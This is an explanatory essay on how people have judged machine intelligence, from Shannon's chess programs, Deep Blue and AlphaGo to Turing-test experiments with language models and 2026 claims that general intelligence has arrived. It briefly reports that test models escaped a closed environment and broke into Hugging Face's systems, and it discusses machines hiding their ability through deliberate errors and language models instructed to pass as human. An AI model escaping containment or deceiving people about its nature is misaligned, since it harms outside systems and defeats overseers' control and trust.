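In principle, a machine could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, then working backwards to find which first moves force a win. Shannon showed that this is hopeless in practice. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about $10^{120}$. A machine checking a million lines a second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

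A practical program therefore stops after a few moves and estimates how good each resulting position is. Shannon gave a rough formula for the estimate:

$$f = 200\,\Delta_{\text{king}} + 9\,\Delta_{\text{queen}} + 5\,\Delta_{\text{rook}} + 3\,(\Delta_{\text{bishop}} + \Delta_{\text{knight}}) + \Delta_{\text{pawn}} - 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{weak}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{moves}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's number minus Black's. "Weak" counts badly placed pawns, and "moves" counts the legal moves a side has. A high score is good for White, and the king's weight of 200 means that losing it outweighs everything else.

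The program then assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself, a rule called *minimax*. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine positions to score. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. That leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. Later programmers found that once the program has scored the first move at +1 and found one reply that reduces the second to −7, it can skip the other replies to the second move, because none of them can make that move worth playing.

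Shannon thought that examining every line to a fixed depth would be too slow, and suggested that a program should use rules of thumb to pick out the promising lines, as strong players do. Early programmers followed this advice, but faster hardware later made the exhaustive approach, known as *brute force*, practical. Hoekenga describes Deep Blue as mostly a brute-force machine, with 480 custom-made chess chips that examined about 200 million possibilities a second. A column in the Washington Examiner calculated that it could examine 36 billion in the three minutes it had for a move.

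Deep Blue relied on a good deal more than "brute force". Its estimate of a position drew on up to 8,000 features, most of which the IBM team had programmed by hand with advice from grandmasters. A rook on an open file raised the estimate, for example, but by less if an enemy pawn blocked the file, and by less again if another piece guarded the pawn. The machine also had about 4,000 opening positions that grandmasters had prepared, and a database of every position with five or fewer pieces left.

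People choose moves differently. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud, and found that the very best considered better moves than players one level below them, but not more moves. The psychologist Neil Charness later followed one player for nine years as he rose from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. By the end, the player knew far more positions but searched no more widely than he had at the beginning.

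### What the same people said afterwards

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. In May 1997 he lost 3.5–2.5 to an improved version in New York. Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World* that this was the first match defeat of Kasparov's career.

| Speaker | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957: a computer will be champion within ten years | 1996: Deep Blue is intelligent |
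| Dreyfus | 1972: computers can't yet play good chess (on his own later account) | 1997: the match has no bearing on whether computers will become intelligent like people |
| Hofstadter | 1979: only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone | 1996: chess doesn't require thought |
| Searle | 1980: running a program never amounts to understanding | 1996: Deep Blue is "a hunk of junk" |
| Kasparov | 1989: a machine that could beat the champion could also write the best plays | Later: Deep Blue was as intelligent as an alarm clock |
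| McDermott | 1996: computers won't challenge the best players for many years | 1997: that was wrong, and Deep Blue is "a little bit intelligent" |

Only Hofstadter and Kasparov changed their view of what winning at chess shows. Simon's predicted date was off by thirty years, but his view of what a win would show stayed the same. No chess result could have changed the philosopher John Searle's view. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, he argued in 1980 that a computer is like someone who answers notes in Chinese by looking up the replies in a book, without understanding a word. He told Hoekenga that, strictly speaking, Deep Blue never played chess, any more than an abacus does accounts.

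Hofstadter's change of mind is the most famous. The Spokesman-Review reported it after the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, so Hofstadter gave up his prediction before any machine had beaten the champion in a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, and that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping wings.

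This can look like a textbook case of moving the goalposts, but much of it is sound reasoning. Three claims were in play:

1. Playing chess at the highest level takes general intelligence.
2. Deep Blue plays chess at the highest level.
3. Deep Blue does not have general intelligence.

The three claims can't all be true. By 1996 the second was nearly established, and the third was obvious, since the machine could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter gave up the first, which he had held in 1979, now that there was a counterexample. The same counterexample applied to Kasparov's claim of 1989. In the terms of the historical argument, these observers had learnt something about the test.

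Hofstadter went further than the evidence, because a machine without *general* intelligence might still think in a narrow way. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, took up this possibility in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He admitted that he had misjudged how soon computers would challenge the best players. He thought Deep Blue was far too narrow to be intelligent in the full sense, but he rejected the usual argument that it didn't think because it only searched. In the newspaper version, which Afflictor reprints, he compared saying that Deep Blue doesn't think to saying that an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

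Hofstadter and McDermott drew opposite conclusions from the same comparison with flight. For Hofstadter, playing chess is like flying and thinking is like flapping, so a machine can play chess without thinking. McDermott compares thinking itself to flying and the human way of thinking to flapping, so a machine can think without doing it the way humans do. They agreed on every fact about the machine but disagreed about whether "thinking" means a result or a way of getting it, which no further chess match could settle.

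Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he got his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence" in the opening game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, when it gave up a pawn for no immediate return. He called it a wonderful and extremely human move. Years later, in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he wrote that Deep Blue was only intelligent "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". In between he had lost to it, accused its makers of foul play and learnt more about how it worked. Turing's remark that people stop seeing thought once they see the causes would explain the change, and so would injured pride. Both affected Kasparov, and his case can't show which one changed his view.

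The clearest fault in reasoning came from Davis, a computer scientist who defended Hofstadter after the 1996 match. Davis said that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction about chess programs, but that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak. He added that if the next program overcame this advantage, the essential point about the power of abstraction would remain. Davis may well be right about abstraction, but a human win can't prove his point if a machine win wouldn't count against it.

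Most of the commentators quoted in 1996 are harder to judge. McDermott, in a message reproduced in *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess* (Dubuque, 1996), summarised a round-up of opinion in the *New York Times*. By his account, Simon had called the machine intelligent, and most of the others had concluded that chess, "contrary to expectation", requires no intelligence. McDermott didn't say whose expectation it was. Commentators found more reasons to discount Deep Blue after the 1997 match. According to Hoekenga, they objected that it had no emotions, wasn't conscious, had only one skill and couldn't even move its own pieces. The last objection had nothing to do with why anyone had thought chess a good test.

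Some critics had a better reason, which was that chess had always been a strange choice. Lanier, in *Why the Deep Blues?*, argued that chess fascinates people because they are bad at it. Understanding a sentence looks much harder to a computer scientist, but nobody holds tournaments in it, because people find it too easy. Time's *Can Machines Think?* asked why humanity's honour should rest on a feat that almost no human can perform.

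Others complained that Deep Blue had taught them nothing about minds, which is easier to defend than the claim that it had no intelligence. Shannon and Turing had both hoped that a chess machine would help explain human thought. Searle thought the only question worth answering with such a machine was how grandmasters find a good move among so many possibilities. Deep Blue wasn't built to answer it, and de Groot's experiments had already shown that grandmasters don't do it by searching more than weaker players. People who had wanted a model of the mind could therefore be disappointed in 1997 without having changed their standards.

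IBM also denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Its own list of questions and answers gave the short answer "no", on the grounds that the machine didn't imitate human thought. Taylor (1997), an AI researcher writing the day after the match, called this ridiculous in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*. He said few problems had been more closely connected with AI since the fifties, and now that his field had won, "don't take it away from us!" Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, had made a similar protest before the match. Nobody can suspect IBM of belittling its own machine to protect human pride, so at least one prominent denial needs another explanation.

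### Go and the change of complaint

If brute force was what disqualified Deep Blue, a machine that won without relying on it should have fared better. Go provided the test.

On Go's board of 19 by 19 lines, the first two moves can be played in 129,960 ways, against 400 in chess, so a program that tries to examine every possible move runs out of time much sooner. Dubuque wrote in 1996 that brute force "fails miserably" at Go and that human ingenuity was still supreme there. The Spokesman-Review quoted Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, who asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be now that chess was ceasing to be one. He suggested Go, or a computer that could fill in a tax return without triggering an audit. Hoekenga reports that David Stork, who worked on pattern recognition, wrote an essay for IBM's website just before the 1997 match. Stork said that a win for Deep Blue would end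 the period in which fast hardware could solve the interesting problems, and that researchers would then turn to problems that needed "real" AI, based on pattern recognition and strategy.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo used deep learning to pick up patterns from an enormous number of games, whereas Deep Blue had relied on thousands of features that people had written in. By the standard Stork set out in 1997, AlphaGo was real artificial intelligence.

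Krašovec uses the aftermath as his main example of the AI effect. He writes that before the match, people thought of Go as the height of creative intuition, and computer scientists expected a machine victory to be at least ten years away. Afterwards, he says, critics dismissed the game as mere mathematics. The writer James Bridle (2023) put Go with chess in a "narrow domain of puzzles", which he contrasted with imagination and creativity. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri (2019) used AlphaGo to argue that AI is less clever than people hope or fear, since Go has fixed rules and a closed environment. Kate Crawford (2021) acknowledged that such programs make surprising moves, but attributed this to the millions of games they play and called it "statistical analysis at scale". Broussard called AlphaGo unintelligent because it lacks consciousness.

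This is thin evidence that people changed their minds. Krašovec doesn't show that any of these critics had ever thought Go a test of intelligence. One of his two sources for the earlier view is a magazine article from 2014, but the other is a book from 2019, three years after the match, when it already made a good story to say that nobody had thought a machine could win. He also says both that experts thought a win was a decade away and that people thought it impossible, which are different beliefs.

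The usual complaint against Deep Blue was that it calculated where a person would recognise a pattern. Nobody could make that complaint about AlphaGo in the same form, and the critics Krašovec quotes make others. Gray and Suri's point about fixed rules is correct, but it was just as correct when people held up Go as the game that needed intuition. Shannon had chosen chess in 1950 partly because its moves and goal were so sharply defined. Critics who had always said that no board game could show much about intelligence are consistent, but those who dismissed Deep Blue for using brute force, and then AlphaGo because Go is only a game, should explain why they didn't raise the second, better objection against Deep Blue, since chess is only a game too.

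A different reply to Crawford's explanation is that strong human players also improve by studying great numbers of games. The player whom Charness followed improved because he had learnt more positions. Learning from games is therefore not a mark against AlphaGo. But AlphaGo needed millions of games, more than any human plays in a lifetime, so a person learns far more from each one. This difference counts heavily against AlphaGo if intelligence is defined partly by how quickly something learns, but not at all if it is defined only by the finished skill.

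Hofstadter later changed his mind again. In an interview titled *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he described how "unreachable goals" had started toppling, beginning with Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov and the programs that beat the best Go players. In 1996 he had thought Deep Blue showed something about chess. Looking back, he saw it as an early sign that computers might come to rival human intelligence, which he had never expected to worry about. He is the best-known example in the historical argument that people will go on explaining away each success, but he stopped doing so.

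### Judging a machine by its moves

Everybody acknowledged that Deep Blue and AlphaGo had won. The games also tested whether experts could tell how good the machines were by watching every move, and the experts judged this poorly.

The mistakes started before there were any chess computers. Shannon describes the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine that drew crowds but had a chess master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing that it must contain a person, because a real machine would always win and the Automaton sometimes lost. Poe was right about the person, but his argument was bad, because it is far easier to build a machine that wins occasionally than one that always wins.

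Kasparov reasoned in a similar way in 1997. According to Distillations, Deep Blue got into trouble in the first game and made an illogical sacrifice, the kind of desperate move that Kasparov expected only from a human. He thought that either someone at IBM had interfered or the machine had shown a flash of creative thinking. His publicist, Mig Greengard, later said that the puzzle was how one player could be godlike and idiotic in the same game. Long after IBM had retired the machine, Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, revealed that a glitch had kept the program from choosing a best move in time, and a safeguard had made it play one at random.

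If this is right, a great player took a random move as a sign of either a human or a creative mind. The story needs some caution because Distillations doesn't say when or where Campbell made his statement, and it gets the score before the final game wrong. It also says that the move troubled Kasparov for the rest of the match, whereas Hoekenga reports that he won the first game easily and said afterwards that the computer had played just as he expected. In her account, the shock came in the second game.

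That game is better documented. Kasparov relied on an "anticomputer" style. Chess programs of the time tended to grab any undefended piece and to play aimlessly when pawns blocked the board, because they had no long-term plan, so he blocked the board and offered a pawn as bait. Deep Blue ignored the pawn and kept up its attack. The play astonished the commentators, some of whom were reminded of Kasparov's great rival Anatoly Karpov, and by Chabris's account it shocked even the machine's developers. Kasparov decided he was lost and resigned. The next day, fans following on the internet showed that he could have drawn.

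So the best player in the world had overestimated the machine. He couldn't explain its moves, took them for signs of great depth, and thought its position was stronger than it was. According to the measurement argument, people may underestimate a machine's strength, but someone who cannot follow an opponent's reasoning may also overestimate the opponent, as happened here.

Without the mistake, the second game might have been a draw, and if the other games had gone as they did, the match would have ended 3–3. Even the actual result is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. If two equal players draw half their games, as these two did, each wins a quarter. The machine's score in each game then has the same odds as two coin tosses, with half a point for each head. To win a six-game match, it needs more than six heads in twelve tosses, so a machine exactly as good as Kasparov would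 win about 39% of the time.

Even so, experts don't have to judge by looking at the moves. A longer match would have removed most of the doubt without anyone understanding more about how the machine played. For chess positions with only a few pieces left, there is a standard better than any match. Programmers have worked out all of these positions, and their databases give the exact result and the best move in each one. According to Dubuque, the best play often broke rules of thumb that players had relied on for generations, and grandmasters had severe trouble against it. In one ending, with a queen and a pawn against a queen, the white king has to wander round the board more than once before the pawn can safely advance. The endgame expert John Roycroft made sense of one such database only with enormous effort and the help of learning programs. An expert who saw the king's moves in an ordinary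 game might well think they were aimless, but the exhaustive calculation shows that they are perfect.

### From winning to understanding

Deep Blue showed that a machine can win at chess without understanding the game, although it is tempting to infer understanding from winning. Kasparov had extended that inference beyond chess in 1989, when he forecast that a champion machine would know all about literature and people.

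Davis illustrated this with simple questions, such as what checkmate is and whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one (it cannot, because bishops only move diagonally). A child who has just learnt the rules can answer these questions, but Deep Blue could not. Davis wrote that all it could do was "to generate a next move of extraordinary quality".

One reply is that the machine couldn't answer because nobody had given it any language, just as a brilliant player who spoke no English would fail the same quiz. This reply has some merit. Davis wrote that the program had no idea of tactics, but the 1997 version at least took account of pinned pieces and blocked files, and McDermott claimed that chess masters could easily read a log of its calculations. When IBM gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match, though, he complained that they showed which lines the computer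 had considered but not why it had chosen one.

Shannon imagined a "dictionary" that avoids the problem of language. It would list every possible chess position, roughly $10^{43}$, with the correct move beside each. A machine that only looked up its moves would play perfectly and would beat Kasparov, Deep Blue and everyone else. Nobody could build the whole dictionary, but the endgame databases are small pieces of it. If looking things up in a list isn't understanding, then perfect play doesn't guarantee understanding. It's fair to object that any player small enough to exist must use a more compact method, which could include some grasp of the game, though the score doesn't show how much.

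Someone who understands a game can also say what would happen if its rules changed. Shannon's example is a rule that lets players pass, which would guarantee White at least a draw from the starting position. If White has a winning move, he plays it. If not, he passes, and Black faces the same position with the sides reversed. White had no winning move there, so Black has none either. A beginner can follow this proof, though it applies to all $10^{120}$ lines of play, more than any machine could ever search. Deep Blue, given the new rule, would have one more move to consider at every turn.

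## Language, from the Turing test to the AGI claims of 2026

Deep Blue had no language, so nobody could ask it what checkmate was. People can question a talking machine on almost any subject, and Alan Turing proposed judging machines by such questioning long before one could hold a conversation.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought it absurd to base the answer on how people commonly use the words, because an opinion poll could then settle it. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In what became the standard version, known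 as the *Turing test*, the interrogator talks to one machine and one person and has to pick the person.

In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

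A machine that had far surpassed people would have to hide this to win Turing's imitation game. Turing admitted that a machine might lose because it thought very differently from a person, but he replied that nobody need worry about this if a machine did play well. On his view, passing is good evidence that a machine thinks, though a machine that fails may still be thinking. Neither result can show that a machine is cleverer than people.

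Turing made two predictions, the first of which could come true without the second. He thought that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

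Turing answered an objection he called "Heads in the Sand", which is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He wrote that few people put it so openly, but that the feeling affects most of those who consider the matter. He thought it was probably strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and rest their belief in human superiority on it. He also thought that people who hold this objection would probably not be interested in any criteria. If he was right, no test would change their minds.

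Turing wrote that other critics would grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that no machine will ever do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour, use words properly, make mistakes or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought most of these claims came from people's experience of machines. They had seen thousands, all clumsy and built for one narrow purpose, and hastily concluded that machines must be like that, so his explanation doesn't depend on fear or pride.

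Turing also answered the suspicion that a machine would merely recite. He pointed out that examiners already use a version of the game when they question a student aloud to find out whether she understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a winter's day" would do as well. The machine answers that it would scan, but that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine says he can't be serious, because the phrase means a typical one. Turing's case for the game depends on interrogators questioning the machine this closely.

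### How a machine came to pass

For decades, programs that fooled anyone did it mostly with tricks. In a public online test, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, still passed as human in 22% of games, compared with 49.7% for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 66% for real people (Jones and Bergen, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). In a controlled experiment a year later, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% (Jones and Bergen, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024).

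Each participant in those studies talked to a single partner, which makes the test easier for the machine. The interrogator has no real person to compare it with, and the machine can pass because the interrogator calls everyone human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, avoided both problems by having each interrogator talk to a person and a machine at the same time and choose between them. Under these conditions, interrogators had correctly identified earlier language models more than 90% of the time.

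The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, the researchers' own university, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes to send messages of up to 300 characters, then said which witness was human, how sure they were and why. The analysis covered 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight messages each.

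The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules of the game and some recent news. The *persona* version added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

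| Machine | Chosen as human, Prolific | Chosen as human, students | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Interrogators would choose the machine as the human half the time if they could not tell the witnesses apart, or if they were bored and guessing. The test included ELIZA to check for guessing. Interrogators chose ELIZA significantly less than half the time, so they were paying some attention. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more than half the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people it was compared with.

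The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. It won 49 of 108 games among the students, and with so few games its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The students may therefore have had some ability to spot it.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, which gave them nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

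By these figures, Turing's first prediction came true about 25 years late. Even the plain versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fooled more than 30% of interrogators overall, though slightly under 30% of the students.

### Why the result changed few minds

Jones and Bergen first released their result in March 2025. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says it "barely made the news" because people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. If that is the whole explanation, the Turing test strongly supports the historical argument, because it had been the best-known test of machine intelligence for 75 years.

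But the experiment gave people good reasons to be unimpressed. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with plain instructions and 73% with the persona. Its intelligence was the same in both conditions, so a few lines about slang and shyness made the difference between failing and passing. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a model with none would simply admit to being an AI. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't make the score a measure of intelligence. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

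The interrogators also asked few questions of the kind Turing had in mind. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in 50% they asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their choices by style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was a gap in the witness's knowledge, so a machine that showed everything it knew would have revealed that it wasn't human.

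Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style can't explain the whole result, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This doesn't follow, because if interrogators decide by style, the witness with the more convincing style wins, and nobody had coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like a slangy nineteen-year-old.

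They conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. They suggest that in 1950 a machine's lack of intelligence would have been the main thing to give it away, and that people began to look for social skill instead as computers became good at logic and numbers. The experiments on what people consider essentially human found a similar shift. This shift could be a way of protecting human pride, but since arithmetic no longer separates people from machines, an interrogator who wants to win has to ask about whatever still does.

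Critics had also doubted the test long before GPT-4.5 passed it, saying that it was too easy, because people credit simple programs with minds, or too hard, because the machine has to lie while the person only has to be honest. Anyone who had said so before 2025 could dismiss the result without being inconsistent. Someone who had called the test decisive and changed her mind only when GPT-4.5 passed would have moved the goalposts, but Scientific American names nobody who did this.

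A simpler reason for the silence may be that many people had been talking to chatbots for more than two years by the time a model passed the standard test, so the news added little to what they had seen for themselves. The success rates had also risen over three studies, from 49.7% to 54% to 73%, and the first two studies already had striking headlines.

The study is weaker evidence about experts. In 2023 Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them. In the three-party experiments, neither such knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots reliably helped. But the participants were ordinary users with no prize for being right. They were right more often when they typed at random or tried to override the machine's instructions, so a trained interrogator who knew these methods might do better.

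### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four other researchers at UC San Diego argued that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They are a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in data science and philosophy.

Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the way people judge one another. People infer that others understand from what they do and say and from the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence adds up. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site that quotes the comment at length, gives their working definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold would be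 arbitrary, but think it is enough that some cases are clear, for example that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university:

- *Turing-test level* means basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- *Expert level* means gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
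- *Superhuman level* means revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think the best models had met the first two by early 2026. They don't require the third, because hardly any human would meet it. If the mathematical proofs reported later that year hold up, some models may have begun to meet the third.

Much of their case is that critics hold language models to standards they don't apply to people. The four answer the complaint that models state falsehoods with confidence by pointing out that people have false memories and biases. Critics also say that models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. To the objection that models have no bodies, the four reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less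 intelligent. According to Johnson, the four also complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an ordinary person.

They suspect that fear also influences critics. Johnson connects their view with Turing's "heads in the sand" objection, and Belkin told her that the subject is emotional because it challenges the belief that humans are uniquely intelligent. Fear may influence some critics, but each of their objections still needs an answer.

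The demand for equal standards is the best part of the argument. It rules out the complaint that a model isn't intelligent because it sometimes makes mistakes, since by that standard no person is intelligent either. But the tiers count only successes. A model that won an olympiad medal and then failed at something a child finds easy would stay on the expert tier. Chen and colleagues can answer that people fail at easy things too, but people who can solve olympiad problems don't usually fail at the same easy things as the models. Equal standards don't settle how much such failures should count, which is the earlier question about strange intelligence.

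The definition is also a problem. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it bias when critics ask that a machine be able to control a body. They can reply that the word "almost" in their definition allows exceptions, or that moving a body is not a cognitive task. Either way, they have to decide which human abilities count, and a critic can decide differently without being biased.

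### The look-up table, and what it proves

In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the more basic objection that intelligence can't simply be a matter of giving the right outputs. His example is a machine that contains nothing but an enormous table, which lists a sensible next reply for every way a conversation could have gone so far. The machine finds the current conversation in the table and prints the reply. It could pass any typed test, but Maudlin says nobody would think it the least bit intelligent, although the people who wrote the table would be intelligent.

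Shannon's imaginary dictionary of chess positions illustrates the same point, but a table for conversation would be far larger. A message in Jones and Bergen's test could be 300 characters long. Even if the earlier characters always left only two sensible choices for the next one, there would be $2^{300}$ possible messages, or about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A table for whole conversations would need an entry for every sequence of such messages.

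Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table but thinks this is irrelevant. He says that once it is clear that an unintelligent system *could* give the right answers, the size of the smallest such system is an open question, and that language models have shown that such a system needn't be bigger than the universe.

His thought experiment refutes the view that intelligence consists only in producing the right outputs. It is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues, who treat behaviour as evidence, because evidence can be good even if we can imagine a case in which it misleads. Wet streets are good evidence of rain, although someone could have hosed down the whole town. Since no look-up table of this kind can exist, a machine that converses well must be doing something else, and the dispute is over whether that something else amounts to intelligence. Maudlin's remark about language models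 assumes that it doesn't.

### Whether it matters how a machine was built

Maudlin's other argument is that inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, and that a sensible person uses everything she knows to find it. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learnt that many people had been working hard to make things that look like fruit. Similarly, when another human being talks sense, she knows that a brain like her own is producing it, but when a computer does, she knows that a large team of engineers built it to do so. Maudlin therefore regards treating the two differently as a proper use of the evidence rather than bias. He would be readier to credit a silicon alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did.

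This is right but incomplete. Engineers trained language models on a vast amount of human writing, so a fluent paragraph from one is weaker evidence of thought than the same paragraph from a person who has read much less. But knowing how a machine was built weakens the inference only by supplying another explanation for what it did. Copying explains an essay on a familiar theme much better than it explains a solution to a problem nobody had solved, because there was no solution to copy. When another participant asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him that such a system was intelligent, he answered that output alone never could. He would then have to study how a machine works to recognise its intelligence, even if it outdid people at every task.

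A reply in *Nature*, Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), goes further and argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, so when a person acts intelligently, we have no explanation other than understanding. Vannacci says that language models work by a known mechanism, the statistical prediction of *tokens* (the pieces of text they generate one after another), and that this explains their behaviour without reference to understanding. He allows that machines could in principle have general intelligence, but asks for evidence that a machine's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for" by its known mechanism.

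No machine could supply that evidence, because every machine does what its mechanism makes it do. People would fail the same test if neuroscience ever produced a complete account of the brain, since that account would explain everything they say. Turing joked in 1952 that people are tempted to define thinking as whatever mental processes they don't understand, and Vannacci's requirement has the same effect.

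He also overstates what anyone knows. Engineers know that they trained a model to predict the next token, but not what happens inside it when it answers a hard question. Bergen, the linguist among the four (not the Turing test researcher with the same surname), told Johnson that they lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci concedes that the complexity makes individual answers hard to trace, but he thinks the general principle is enough of an explanation. We also know the general principle that evolution favours organisms that reproduce, but it doesn't tell us whether a given organism can think.

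### Whether intelligence needs goals of its own

Will Conner, who described himself as no expert, raised an objection about agency on Daily Nous. He wrote that, on a plausible view, a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals when its situation changes, and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't form independent goals, but answer that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Conner objects that they assert this without argument.

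The Oracle example does rebut the claim that *intelligence* requires goals. The claim that *general* intelligence requires them is harder to rebut, because people decide what to do next all day, and deciding takes thought. If deciding what to do next is one of the cognitive tasks in the definition, a system that can't do it has a real gap. If it isn't, Chen and colleagues should say why.

The evidence has also changed since February. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had started the test, so the incident doesn't show that the models set their own ultimate goals, but they did much more than wait for questions. Critics who relied on chatbots being passive would now need to say how much independence is enough.

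### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He said people might later decide that AGI had arrived with this model, and he ended the briefing with the words quoted in the title.

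Brockman was careful about how much he claimed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as leaving it "up to the reader to decide" before adding, "I think we're there." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI achieved, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Swiss newspaper Blick, in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, reports that he also said AGI was not a sharp threshold that anyone could measure mathematically, and comments that nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

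OpenAI has definitions of AGI that someone could try to check. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in the launch materials. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter, adds that OpenAI left out results from GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The omission doesn't show that Astra falls short of the charter's definition, but OpenAI had welcomed the AGI era without publishing the result closest to that definition.

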